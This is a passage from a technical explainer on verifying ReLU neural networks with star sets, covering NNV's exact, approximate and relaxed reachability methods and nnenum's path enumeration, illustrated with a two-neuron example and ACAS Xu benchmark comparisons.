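The network is affine on each region, so one LP per output constraint is enough to check the property there. A known algorithm lists the regions without trying all 2ᴺ combinations. Ferlez and Shoukry conclude that for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify such a network grows polynomially with the number of neurons. They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minima of linear functions. In their tests on random lattice networks with two inputs, the time to list the regions grew almost in proportion to the number of regions.

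The number of inputs is in the exponent of the bound, so the running time can still grow exponentially as inputs are added. The result is therefore compatible with the proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete, because that proof uses a network input for every variable of the 3-SAT problem. The result also doesn't extend to deep networks in general. In some of them, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and rewriting one of those as a lattice network would take exponentially many neurons.

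For a deep network, the bound applies one layer at a time, because the next layer's boundaries are hyperplanes within each region left by the earlier layers. Multiplying the limits for six layers of 50 neurons gives about 10³⁸ regions, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) but still far above 70,631. The rest of the gap exists because most boundaries never cross a small box of inputs, and because each split leaves a smaller piece, over which neurons that were unstable on the whole set often become stable.

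To benefit from this, an implementation has to detect empty pieces. The published pseudocode computes each neuron's range once, before the layer's first split. In the three-neuron example, it would compute a range of −1 to 1 for z₃ over the whole square and so split star −− as well. One half would have the constraints α₁ + α₂ ≤ −0.5, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ ≥ 0, which contradict one another. The pseudocode doesn't test for empty pieces. If a program discards them as they appear, on a network with one hidden layer it ends up with the regions that Ferlez and Shoukry count.

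The geometric limit doesn't help when a network has more inputs than neurons, because the sum then equals 2ᴺ. Tran and colleagues ran into this with small networks that read 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They looked for the largest simultaneous change to all pixels that a network could provably withstand. On a network with 140 neurons, the exact method proved robustness up to a change of 0.0058 per pixel and ran out of memory beyond that. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it hit the one-hour limit. The older polyhedron method, though slower, had finished a digit network with 250 neurons in 223 seconds on four cores with a much larger change of 0.7, but only seven pixels could vary.

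Splitting works for any piecewise linear activation function, with one star per piece. NNV's exact method also handles the saturating linear function, which is 0 below 0, 1 above 1 and the identity in between, so a neuron can split a star into three. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) covers more functions of this type and allows unbounded input sets. Splitting can't give an exact analysis of curved functions such as the sigmoid, because the image of a star under them is generally not a union of stars.

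### Sharing the work among processors

Stars do not interact after a split, so different processors can handle them without communicating. The published algorithm runs a parallel loop over the stars that enter a layer, collects the results, and starts the next loop. On one ACAS Xu case, it took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, which is almost perfect scaling. On ninety cores it took 31 seconds, only 2.6 times faster than on ten.

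Some of this loss is inherent in looping over stars. The first layer receives a single star, so only one core is busy there, and a case with few stars can never use many cores. The polyhedron method uses the same loop. On a case that ended with 16 polyhedra, it took 249 seconds on four cores of a desktop computer and 233 seconds on ninety cores of an Amazon server. The processors differ, but the extra 86 cores evidently helped very little.

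The loop must also keep all of a layer's stars in memory until the next layer begins, which is why it failed on the 140-neuron image network. The nnenum verifier avoids this by following one star through to the output before starting on the next. Its developers still describe it as a complete star-set method in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

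### The 2019 experiments on ACAS Xu

The main test in the 2019 paper covers 17 combinations of a network and a property, all of which turned out to be safe. One concerns φ1, which requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay at or below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. Five concern φ3. The other eleven concern φ4, which forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and flying away at a lower speed than the ownship. (The paper calls the last two φ2 and φ3, but the numbers here are those of Katz and colleagues.)

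Tran and colleagues used an Amazon server with 96 cores and 384 gigabytes of memory. They ran the exact star method and the polyhedron method on 90 cores, and the over-approximate methods on one. Reluplex can use only one core. The time limit was 24 hours for Reluplex and one hour for the polyhedron method. The table gives the total time for each property.

| Property | Cases | Reluplex, one core (seconds) | Exact stars, 90 cores (seconds) | Polyhedra, 90 cores | Zonotopes, one core |
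|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 1 | 5,986 | 1,481 | timed out | proved it |
| φ3 | 5 | 5,020 | 219 | timed out on all 5 | proved none |
| φ4 | 11 | 4,188 | 270 | finished 10 | proved 4 |

The exact star method settled all 17 cases. Tran and colleagues report that it was 18.9 times faster than Reluplex on average, which is the mean of 17 separate ratios ranging from 4 to 62. In total, it took 1,970 seconds and Reluplex took 15,194, which is less than eight times as long, because the slowest case, φ1, also had the smallest speedup. The input set for φ1 is much larger because it leaves the intruder's direction and heading completely open, so it probably crosses many more neuron boundaries.

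Much of the advantage also comes from the ninety cores. In the one case that Tran and colleagues timed on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. The experiment therefore shows that splitting stars is easy to parallelize, unlike Reluplex, but not that it needs less computation.

The speedup over polyhedra is better established, because both methods used the same cores and the same splitting scheme. Stars were 36 to 80 times faster in the ten cases that the polyhedron method finished. On φ3, the polyhedron paper reports 345, 188 and 107 polyhedra for three of the networks, and the later 2020 NNV paper reports the same numbers of stars. Both papers used four cores of the same type of desktop processor, and the times fell from 4,638, 2,138 and 1,037 seconds with polyhedra to between 2.0 and 2.4 seconds with stars. On φ4, the polyhedron method ended with fewer pieces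 than the star method (16 against 157 on one network), perhaps because it deletes pieces that lie inside others.

The zonotope method took at most a tenth of a second per network but proved only 5 of the 17 cases. Its reported average speedup of 12,734 times over Reluplex includes the 12 cases where it reached no verdict. Tran and colleagues ran their own MATLAB version of the method rather than its inventors' tool.

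The selected cases exclude unsafe networks. On these, a search can stop at the first counterexample, but the exact star method still computes the whole reachable set. In the 2020 comparison, Tran and colleagues included the three networks that violate φ3. Reluplex took 1 to 3 seconds on each, about as long as the star method took with four cores.

The 2019 comparison also leaves out ReluVal, an exact tool that bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals and splits the input range when the bounds are too loose. The 2020 paper added it, along with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. All the tools ran on a desktop computer with four cores and settled φ3 and φ4 on all 45 networks.

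| Tool | φ3, total seconds | φ4, total seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| NNV, exact stars | 1,371 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 |

NNV had become much faster in the meantime. The case that had taken 31 seconds on ninety server cores now took 9 seconds on four cores. The main change was to solve fewer LPs. A layer of 50 neurons needs 100 LPs for each star, so 10,000 stars need a million. The new version first estimates each neuron's range from the ranges of the predicate variables alone, which needs no optimization, and skips the LPs for any neuron the estimate shows to be stable.

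Even so, ReluVal was about three times faster on φ3 and 17 times faster on φ4, and on φ3 it was slower than the star method on only two networks. ACAS Xu suits ReluVal well because the networks have only five inputs, so their input range is easy to cut into small boxes. The 2020 comparison omitted φ1 and φ2, partly because they took so long to run.

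## Over-approximation in NNV: giving up precision for speed

The exact star method is slow on a property like φ1 because every unstable neuron can turn one star into two. In the same 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues described a second method that never splits stars. At each unstable neuron, it replaces the ReLU function with a slightly larger region bounded by straight lines, so only one star passes through each layer. The final star is an over-approximation, so the method can prove that a property holds but not that it is violated.

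### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input x ranges from l to u over the current star, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU on this range is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region around it is the triangle with those three corners. If β stands for the neuron's output, the sides of the triangle are

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x, and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

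The first two inequalities hold because ReLU(x) is the larger of 0 and x. The third holds because the graph of ReLU never rises above the line segment from (l, 0) to (u, u).

The algorithm adds β as a new predicate variable. Since x is already a linear function of the predicate variables, the three inequalities become three new rows of the constraints Pα ≤ q. The algorithm then sets the neuron's entry to zero in the center and in every existing generator, and adds a generator with a 1 in that entry and zeros elsewhere. The neuron's output is now β, which the new constraints bound in terms of x. Stable neurons need no new variable, because the algorithm treats them as the exact method does.

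*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies the same rule to networks that take images as input and gives a small numerical example. The neuron's input is −1 + α and ranges from −3 to 1, so the constraints are β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α. In the 2019 pseudocode, the constant in the third constraint does not match the inequality and would exclude outputs the network can produce, so implementations should start from the inequality.

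The triangle is the tightest convex region with linear sides for a single ReLU, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* points out. Two earlier methods, DeepZ and DeepPoly, use looser shapes. DeepZ, the zonotope method, needs a parallelogram. Its upper side is the same as the triangle's, but its lower side runs parallel to that through the origin, so it allows negative outputs. DeepPoly keeps the upper side and only one of the two lower sides, which limits the number of constraints. The missing side matters when a later layer multiplies the neuron by a negative weight, because the neuron's lower bound then determines an upper bound in that layer.

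### The two-neuron network again

In the network from the previous section, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The exact method found a maximum y of 2.5.

Interval bounds treat the two neurons separately. Since z₁ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and z₂ from −2 to 2, the hidden outputs are at most 2.5 and 2, so y ≤ 4.5. No input brings y close to 4.5, because z₁ is largest at (1, 1) and z₂ at (1, −1).

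For the triangles, the predicate variables α₁ and α₂ are again the two inputs. The upper side for the first neuron has slope 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5) = 0.625, and for the second 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. This gives

β₁ ≤ 0.625(z₁ + 1.5) = 1.25 + 0.625α₁ + 0.625α₂,

β₂ ≤ 0.5(z₂ + 2) = 1 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂.

Adding the two lines gives

y = β₁ + β₂ ≤ 2.25 + 1.125α₁ + 0.125α₂.

The right-hand side is largest at α = (1, 1), where it equals 2.25 + 1.125 + 0.125 = 3.5. The star contains this point, with β₁ = 2.5 and β₂ = 1, so an LP would return exactly 3.5.

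| Method | Upper bound on y | Sets at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.5 | 1 |
| Triangles | 3.5 | 1 |
| Exact splitting | 2.5 | 4 |

The whole error comes from the second neuron. At the input (1, 1), the first neuron's output is 2.5, which is the only value the triangle allows. At the same input, z₂ is 0, so ReLU(z₂) is also 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 1. A convex region around both neurons' outputs together would give 2.5, so the error comes from relaxing one neuron at a time.

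If outputs of 3.6 or more are unsafe, the triangles prove the property but the intervals do not. If outputs of 2.6 or more are unsafe, the exact method still proves the property, but the approximate star touches the unsafe region, so NNV returns "unknown".

### Where the time goes

To draw a triangle, the algorithm needs l and u, and finding them exactly takes two LPs per neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it needs at most 600 LPs, whereas the exact method solves new ones for every star. But each LP is larger, because every unstable neuron adds a variable and three constraints, so the LPs take longer to solve with each layer. In the worst case, the last star of an ACAS Xu network has 305 variables and 910 constraints.

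NNV has three ways to solve fewer linear programs. One, which the exact method also uses, is to estimate each neuron's input range from the ranges of the predicate variables. Suppose the example network has a second hidden layer whose neurons receive y − 5, y − 4 and y − 3. Since y never exceeds 2.5, all three are always inactive.

| Input to the neuron | Estimate from predicate variables | Zonotope | LPs | True range |
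|---|---|---|---|---|
| y − 5 | −5 to −0.5 | −5.94 to −1.5 | −5 to −1.5 | −5 to −2.5 |
| y − 4 | −4 to 0.5 | −4.94 to −0.5 | −4 to −0.5 | −4 to −1.5 |
| y − 3 | −3 to 1.5 | −3.94 to 0.5 | −3 to 0.5 | −3 to −0.5 |

The estimate uses only β₁ ≤ 2.5 and β₂ ≤ 2, so it gives the same bound on y as the intervals, 4.5. That bound shows that the first neuron is inactive, so NNV skips its LPs. The estimate is inconclusive for the second neuron, but one LP for the maximum would be enough to decide.

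The second saving is the zonotope pre-filter, which NNV's developers added in 2021. Each star carries a zonotope that encloses it, and NNV reads a neuron's range from the zonotope before it considers an LP. In the example, the parallelograms of the zonotope method replace β₁ with 0.625z₁ + 0.47 + 0.47ε₁ and β₂ with 0.5z₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ lie between −1 and 1. The sum is

y = 1.28 + 1.125α₁ + 0.125α₂ + 0.47ε₁ + 0.5ε₂.

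Adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives a range of −0.94 to 3.5 without any optimization. The upper bound equals the LP's because the parallelogram and the triangle share their upper side, and it shows that the y − 4 neuron is inactive. The filter doesn't reduce precision, since NNV still solves LPs for the undecided neurons. It also helps the exact method, which needs the same information to decide whether to split.

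For the third neuron, even the LPs return a range that crosses zero. NNV therefore adds a triangle relaxation for a neuron that is never active, so the error in one layer causes another error in the next.

### Relaxed stars

The third saving does reduce precision. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* introduced it in 2021 for networks that label every pixel of an image. The user chooses what share of the LPs to solve. For the remaining neurons, NNV draws the triangle from the estimated range, which is at least as wide as the true one. A wider range gives a larger triangle that contains the one from the true range, so the result is still sound.

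For the neuron with input w = y − 3, the LPs give an upper limit of 0.5 for w, so the upper side of the triangle is (w + 3)/7. With the estimated limit of 1.5, the upper side becomes (w + 3)/3. This raises the neuron's largest output in the star from 0.5 to about 1.17, although the true output is always 0.

A relaxation factor between 0 and 1 controls how much precision NNV gives up for speed. At 0, NNV solves every LP it needs and produces the ordinary approximate star. At 1, it relies entirely on estimated neuron ranges. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, states that the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set. The approximate star can therefore prove anything a relaxed star can. NNV also offers several rules for choosing which neurons get LPs, such as picking those with the widest estimated ranges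 or the largest triangle relaxations.

The developers report that relaxation shortens verification substantially when ReLU layers take up most of the time, including on ordinary classification networks. It does not make the largest networks feasible to verify. The tutorial in VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation* sets the relaxation factor to 0.5 but warns that even relaxed analysis may be infeasible for networks that label full street scenes.

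### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh does the same from −1 to 1. NNV handles both only by over-approximation. As with the triangle, it introduces one new predicate variable and encloses the curve with a few straight lines.

For positive inputs, the sigmoid bends downwards, so the straight line between two points on it lies below the curve and every tangent lies above. If x ranges from 0 to 2, the line between the end points and the tangents at both ends form a thin triangle. At x = 1 this triangle allows outputs from 0.690 to 0.750, and the true value is 0.731. For negative inputs, the tangents lie below the curve and the line between the end points lies above. When the range crosses zero, the curve bends both ways, but two parallel lines enclose it. One passes through each end point, and both have the smaller of the two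 end slopes. This works because the curve is at least that steep everywhere in between.

Sigmoid networks are harder to verify than ReLU networks because every sigmoid neuron needs a new variable, since none is exactly linear, and NNV has no exact method to try when the result is "unknown". The user can still split the input set into smaller pieces and analyze each one. This can narrow the range of inputs to each neuron, which brings the upper and lower bounding lines closer together. At the midpoint, the gap between them is about 0.01 on the range from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 on the range from 0 to 2.

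NNV's developers have since built a variant for sigmoid and tanh networks that finds bounds by substituting linear bounds back through the layers, as DeepPoly does, instead of solving LPs. It can constrain each neuron with four linear constraints, with two, or with only a lower and an upper bound. In their tests, the original star method was the most precise and the slowest.

### What the approximate method proves

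Of the 17 safe ACAS Xu cases from 2019, the approximate star method proved 14, NNV's version of DeepPoly proved 6 and zonotopes proved 5. The star method took about 6 seconds on one core for most networks. On φ1 it took 14 seconds, about a hundredth of the exact method's time on ninety cores. All three approximate methods proved φ1, so the network probably satisfies it with a wide margin. The star method proved all eleven cases of φ4 but only two of the five cases of φ3. The 2019 paper numbers these two properties φ3 and φ2, respectively.

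In the 2020 tests on all 45 networks, Tran and colleagues found that the approximate star method proved φ4 on 32 networks in a total of 19 seconds, where zonotopes proved it on one and DeepPoly on none. On φ3, where the star method proved 29, DeepPoly proved 19. (The summary table gives 10 for DeepPoly, but the text and the results for individual networks both give 19.)

The tests on image networks measured the largest change per pixel that each method could prove harmless. For the network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, the approximate star reached 0.0048, while DeepPoly and the zonotope method both reached 0.0046. The exact method reached at least 0.0058. On the two networks with a single hidden layer, all three approximate methods gave identical results, so the choice of shape mattered only when approximation errors could build up over several layers.

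The approximate method tends to fail on the networks where the exact method is slowest, because many stars mean many unstable neurons, and each of those adds error to the approximation. For φ3, the exact method produced more than 8,000 stars on nine of the 45 networks, and the approximate method returned "unknown" on all nine. It proved every safe network with fewer than 1,800 stars. The exact method spent 1,171 of its 1,371 seconds on the 16 networks that the approximate method left undecided. Running the approximate method first and the exact method only on those 16 would have taken 1,223 seconds, about a tenth less.

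### NNV's order of attack

NNV nevertheless runs its methods roughly from fastest to slowest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes the NNV developers' description of the sequence they used in the contest.

1. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and stops if one of them violates the property.
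2. It computes a relaxed star and stops if this proves the property.
3. It computes the approximate star with the zonotope pre-filter.
4. It runs the exact method, where the network allows it, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

The first step can only find violations, the second and third can only prove that there are none, and the exact method can do either. The 2020 version ran simulations after a proof failed. Simulating first makes sense because running a network on one input takes far less time than computing a reachable set, and time spent on approximations is wasted if the network is unsafe.

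The developers adjust the sequence for each set of test problems. Depending on the size of the network and the input, NNV may start with any of the approximate methods or go straight to the exact one. For networks too large for any of these methods, NNV can give a probabilistic verdict instead.

### The 2026 tests

Tumlin and colleagues compared the three kinds of star on 20 cases each of φ3 and φ4 and on 50 cases with networks trained by reinforcement learning. They stopped any run that reached 900 seconds. The relaxed version solved LPs for the half of the neurons with the widest ranges. The comparison also includes the AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. Each cell gives the number of cases verified, violated, unknown and timed out, in that order, followed by the mean time per case.

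| Method | φ3 (20 cases) | φ4 (20 cases) | Reinforcement learning (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, exact | 8 / 3 / 0 / 9, 58.23 s | 9 / 3 / 0 / 8, 83.99 s | 32 / 15 / 1 / 2, 5.36 s |
| NNV, approximate | 10 / 3 / 7 / 0, 0.69 s | 9 / 3 / 8 / 0, 0.90 s | 32 / 14 / 4 / 0, 0.14 s |
| NNV, relaxed | 1 / 2 / 17 / 0, 0.30 s | 1 / 2 / 17 / 0, 0.30 s | 32 / 14 / 4 / 0, 0.08 s |
| MathWorks library | 0 / 3 / 17 / 0, 0.06 s | 0 / 1 / 19 / 0, 0.07 s | 20 / 11 / 19 / 0, 0.04 s |

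With a time limit, the approximate method did at least as well as the exact one at proving properties. It proved two more cases of φ3 and the same number on the other two sets, in about a second or less per case. The exact method's only advantage in the counts was one more violation found among the reinforcement-learning networks. Its mean times are also too low, because they can't include the runs that timed out. For φ3, nine runs of 900 seconds would alone bring the mean above 400 seconds.

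The nine timeouts on φ3 are surprising, because NNV's exact method took at most 400 seconds on any network in the 2020 tests, which ran on a desktop computer. The 2026 machine was much more powerful, so the cause is probably NNV's setup for the test, such as the number of cores it used. The exact method's single "unknown" is also odd, since a complete method should either settle a case or run out of time or memory.

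Relaxation was not worthwhile on the ACAS Xu networks, where it saved well under a second per case but reduced the number of proofs from 10 to 1 on φ3 and from 9 to 1 on φ4. On the reinforcement-learning networks, it lost no proofs and took a little over half the time. Those networks are evidently easy enough to verify with looser bounds, or have few neurons for which the bounds matter.

The MathWorks library proved none of the ACAS Xu cases, but the comparison uses its weaker method. The library also has a more precise method based on DeepPoly, which in the tested release can only check whether the network's top-scoring label stays the same. For properties defined by linear inequalities on the outputs, such as φ3 and φ4, the library offers only interval bounds, according to its documentation. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The result therefore shows that stars are more precise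 than intervals, as the two-neuron example already suggests, but provides little evidence about how they compare with DeepPoly.

On two sets of networks that process images and sensor data, the library again had to use interval bounds, but NNV's approximate stars did little better. In the first set, OVAL21, neither tool proved any of the 30 cases. NNV found 10 violations and the library found 9, but NNV timed out on 6 cases and averaged 33 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for the library. In the second set, 62 cases about the remaining useful life of equipment, the two tools gave identical counts, and NNV was about twice as fast.

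Tumlin and colleagues could use the library's DeepPoly method only on a classifier for handwritten digits. They tested 25 images at four sizes of allowed change per pixel, and both tools proved every case. The library took about 10 seconds at every size. NNV, with relaxed stars, took 6 seconds at the smallest change, 1/255 of the pixel range, and 35 seconds at the largest, 8/255. NNV's time probably grows because a larger change makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron enlarges the later LPs.

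## How nnenum enumerates and prunes the cases

NNV runs its approximate and exact methods one after the other, each on the whole input set. nnenum combines them in a single search, which splits star sets as the exact method does but can drop a star as soon as a fast over-approximation shows that it is safe. The exact part came first, in Bak and colleagues' 2020 paper on path enumeration. A *path* is one combination of active and inactive neurons through the whole network.

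### One star at a time

Where NNV's exact method goes through the network layer by layer, nnenum follows one star to the output and only then goes back for the others:

```
verify(input set I, unsafe set U):
    stack ← [I as a star set, before the first layer]
    while the stack is not empty:
        S ← take the newest star off the stack
        move S forward to its next unstable neuron n, or to the output
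        if S has reached the output:
            if S overlaps U:
                return "violated" and an input from the overlap
        else:
            add a copy of S with input(n) ≤ 0 and output(n) = 0
            add S with input(n) ≥ 0
    return "holds"
```

nnenum moves stars forward and splits them as NNV's exact method does. Both stars from a split are further along in the network than their parent, so the loop always ends.

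This order is called depth-first search. Each split leaves one star waiting, so on an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, at most about 300 stars wait at any time. One of the harder cases, φ2 on network 4-2, has 484,555 paths. (The two numbers in a network's name stand for the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.)

The search also stops at the first violation. Suppose outputs of 2 or more are unsafe in the two-neuron network from the previous sections. nnenum first follows the star on which both neurons are active, and solving one LP at the output gives an unsafe input such as (1, 0). It never explores the other three stars, whereas the layer-by-layer method would build all four before checking any.

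Bak and colleagues measured the effect of search order on properties φ1 to φ4 for all 45 networks, 180 cases in total, with a limit of ten minutes per case on a laptop. With an order close to NNV's, the program settled 90 cases, all of φ3 and φ4 and none of φ1 or φ2. With depth-first search, it settled the same 90 and another 34, all of them violations of φ2. Order matters little on safe networks because the program has to follow every path anyway. For φ3 on network 1-1, the time fell only from 561 to 526 seconds.

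### Fewer linear programs

Bak's (2020) slides, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, describe how he repeatedly found and fixed the slowest part of the program. At first the program spent most of its time making unnecessary copies of sets. After he fixed that, it spent most of its time solving LPs to find out whether neurons were unstable. Most of the optimizations therefore avoid LPs. None of them changes the set of paths that nnenum explores.

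The baseline version makes two copies of the star, requires the neuron's input to be at most zero in one and at least zero in the other, and uses an LP to check whether each copy is empty. Computing the input's minimum and maximum over the original star instead also takes two LPs but no copies. This change alone cut the time for φ3 on network 1-1 from 526 to 232 seconds.

nnenum needs only the signs of the minimum and maximum, however, and a *concrete execution* often supplies one of them. Along with each star, nnenum carries one actual point of the star and passes it through the same layers. If the neuron's input is positive at this point, the maximum must be positive too, so only the minimum is in doubt and one LP decides the matter. If the minimum turns out to be negative, the point where the LP found it lies in the inactive half of the split and becomes that half's concrete point.

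In the two-neuron network, nnenum starts from the center of the input square, (0, 0), where z₁ = 0.5. One LP finds that the minimum of z₁ is −1.5, at (−1, −1), so the first neuron is unstable. After the split, (0, 0) stays with the active half and (−1, −1) goes with the inactive half. z₂ is 0 at both points, which doesn't show whether it can be positive or negative, so nnenum needs two LPs for z₂ in each half.

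The zonotope pre-filter, which NNV adopted a year later, can make the remaining LP unnecessary. In nnenum, the zonotope and the star have the same center and generators and differ only in their constraints.

Zonotopes can't represent the constraint that a split adds. The simplest solution is to ignore it. The zonotope still contains the star, because the constraint only makes the star smaller, but it becomes a looser approximation of the star with every split. On φ3 for network 1-1, the zonotope filter cut the time from 116 to 80 seconds. On φ1 for the same network, where the input set is much larger, it cut the time only from 166 to 159 seconds.

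Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the zonotope's intervals after each split. In the example, the piece where z₁ ≤ 0 has the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ −0.5. Since α₂ is at least −1, α₁ can be at most 0.5, and the same holds for α₂ by symmetry. Both intervals shrink from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5] without an LP. The next split, on z₂ ≤ 0, adds the constraint α₁ ≤ α₂, which doesn't shrink the box any further by itself. Combined with the first constraint, it implies that 2α₁ ≤ −0.5, so α₁ is at most −0.25, but finding this bound takes an LP.

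The two versions give different bounds for a third hidden neuron with z₃ = x₁. The LP version of the contraction proves that this neuron is inactive on the piece. The simple version leaves an upper bound of 0.5 on z₃, so nnenum has to solve an LP for that neuron. However, the LP version needs two LPs per network input after each split, which is ten for ACAS Xu and far more for image networks.

nnenum can check whether a neuron is stable when it reaches that neuron, or check the whole layer as soon as a star enters it. A neuron that is stable over the whole star is also stable on every piece of it, so an early check is done once instead of being repeated for every piece that earlier splits created. Splitting on ten earlier neurons can create 1,024 pieces. The drawback of checking early is that nnenum has to recompute the bounds of unstable neurons after each split.

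The rows of the table add the changes one at a time. The first column of numbers shows how many cases finished within ten minutes, based on the run times Bak and colleagues list for each case.

| Version | Cases settled (of 180) | φ1, network 1-1 (seconds) | φ3, network 1-1 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer order | 90 | timed out | 561 |
| Depth-first order | 124 | timed out | 526 |
| Minimum and maximum by LP | 131 | 399 | 232 |
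| Concrete executions | 147 | 166 | 116 |
| Concrete executions and zonotope | 147 | 159 | 80 |
| Whole layer checked early | 152 | 129 | 58 |
| Zonotope contracted with LPs | 157 | 65 | 103 |
| Zonotope contracted without LPs | 166 | 50 | 58 |
| The same on 12 threads | 180 | 10 | 12 |

The two contraction rows show alternative methods, each added to the version with early checks. Contraction more than halved the time on φ1 but saved none on φ3, where the LP version nearly doubled the time. Bak and colleagues kept the version without LPs. When tested without concrete executions, the zonotope settled only 131 cases, no more than plain minimum and maximum LPs. Most of the gain on the hard cases therefore came from the concrete executions and the contraction, and little from the zonotope in its original form.

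Each of the 12 threads in the last row keeps its own stack of stars. The threads periodically compare how many stars they have left, and if one has run out, the others move some of theirs to a shared queue. In an earlier comparison on φ2 for network 4-2, every tool either ran out of memory or failed to finish in 55 minutes. nnenum took 655 seconds on this case with one thread on the laptop, and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. On both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the run time, up to the number of physical cores. NNV's layer-by-layer loop gained much less from extra cores.

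### Times against other tools

Bak and colleagues compared the finished version of nnenum with NNV's exact method, Marabou, and Neurify, the successor to ReluVal. Only nnenum solved all 180 cases within ten minutes each, and its slowest case took 408 seconds. No two tools gave conflicting results.

Neurify was faster on every network for φ1. That property sets an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score, and the scores stay so far below it that a crude over-approximation is enough. nnenum's exact search follows every path, however distant the unsafe region is. Bak and colleagues point out that φ1 is a strange requirement, because the system compares the five scores with one another, so their absolute size is irrelevant. On φ2 to φ4, nnenum was generally faster on cases that took more than about two seconds. Neurify was faster on easier cases, partly because nnenum needs 0.6 seconds just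 to start Python, and Neurify had solved 80 cases by then.

The remaining properties each concern a single network. The input set of φ6 consists of two boxes, which Bak and colleagues ran separately. All times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool gave no result.

| Property | Verdict | nnenum | Neurify | NNV, exact | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ5 | holds | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| φ6, first box | holds | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
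| φ6, second box | holds | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| φ7 | violated | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| φ8 | violated | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| φ9 | holds | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| φ10 | holds | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

On φ9, NNV and nnenum both explored 338,600 paths, but nnenum was 143 times faster. Judging by the table of optimizations, its 12 threads account for a factor of about five, and the rest comes from faster processing of each star. nnenum also beat Neurify and ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich. ERAN took 318 seconds, not counting the time its developers spent finding out that cutting the input range into 6,300 regions works well for this property. A comparison of only NNV with Neurify would have wrongly suggested that path enumeration is the wrong method for φ9. Bak and colleagues quote Ken McMillan, a researcher in model checking, as saying that "you can't properly evaluate a technique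 without an efficient implementation".

How long depth-first search takes to find a violation depends heavily on luck, as the two violated properties show. The search found a violation of φ8 almost immediately, but for φ7, whose input set covers nearly the whole operating range, it explored hundreds of millions of paths over 99 minutes before finding one.

All these measurements come from small networks with five inputs, and Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their optimizations to the ACAS Xu networks. They also tried the program on image networks with thousands of neurons, where it worked only if the allowed change to the image was small enough. They concluded that enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks and that over-approximation with refinement would probably work better.

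### Splitting only when an over-approximation fails

Over-approximating the whole network in one pass, as NNV's approximate method does, helped little on ACAS Xu. It proved 68 of the 180 cases, but the exact search was also quick on those, and the largest difference was 3.1 seconds against 1.2. An over-approximation can prove much more if it starts partway through the network, from a star that a few splits have already made smaller.

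Bak named his first version of this idea *execution-guided over-approximation* in 2020. The follow-up paper, *nnenum* (2021), develops it into the tool's main method. In the pseudocode, it adds a test before the split:

```
        else if an over-approximation of the remaining layers,
                started from S, does not overlap U:
            drop S
        else:
            split S at n as before
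```

Since the over-approximation contains every output that S can lead to, dropping S cannot miss a violation. If the test fails, nnenum splits S and in the worst case ends up with the same stars as the exact search, so the method is still complete. nnenum can also try several over-approximations in turn, starting with a zonotope, which needs no LPs, then using a star set with triangle relaxations if the zonotope is too loose.

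The two-neuron network, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, shows how a single split can be enough. The property is y ≤ 3.4, but the triangles gave an upper bound of 3.5 on y, so the first test fails. Suppose the program then splits on z₂.

- Where z₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron's output is exactly α₁ − α₂. The range of z₁ is still −1.5 to 2.5, so its triangle has not changed, and y ≤ 1.25 + 0.625α₁ + 0.625α₂ + α₁ − α₂ = 1.25 + 1.625α₁ − 0.375α₂. The right-hand side is largest at (1, −1), where it equals 3.25.
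- Where z₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron's output is 0, so y is the first neuron's output, which is at most 2.5.

Both bounds are below 3.4, so two stars prove the property, while full enumeration needs four. For the stricter property y ≤ 2.6, the half with z₂ ≤ 0 needs no further split, but the other half must be split on z₁. The two resulting parts reach 2.5 and 1.5, so three stars are enough.

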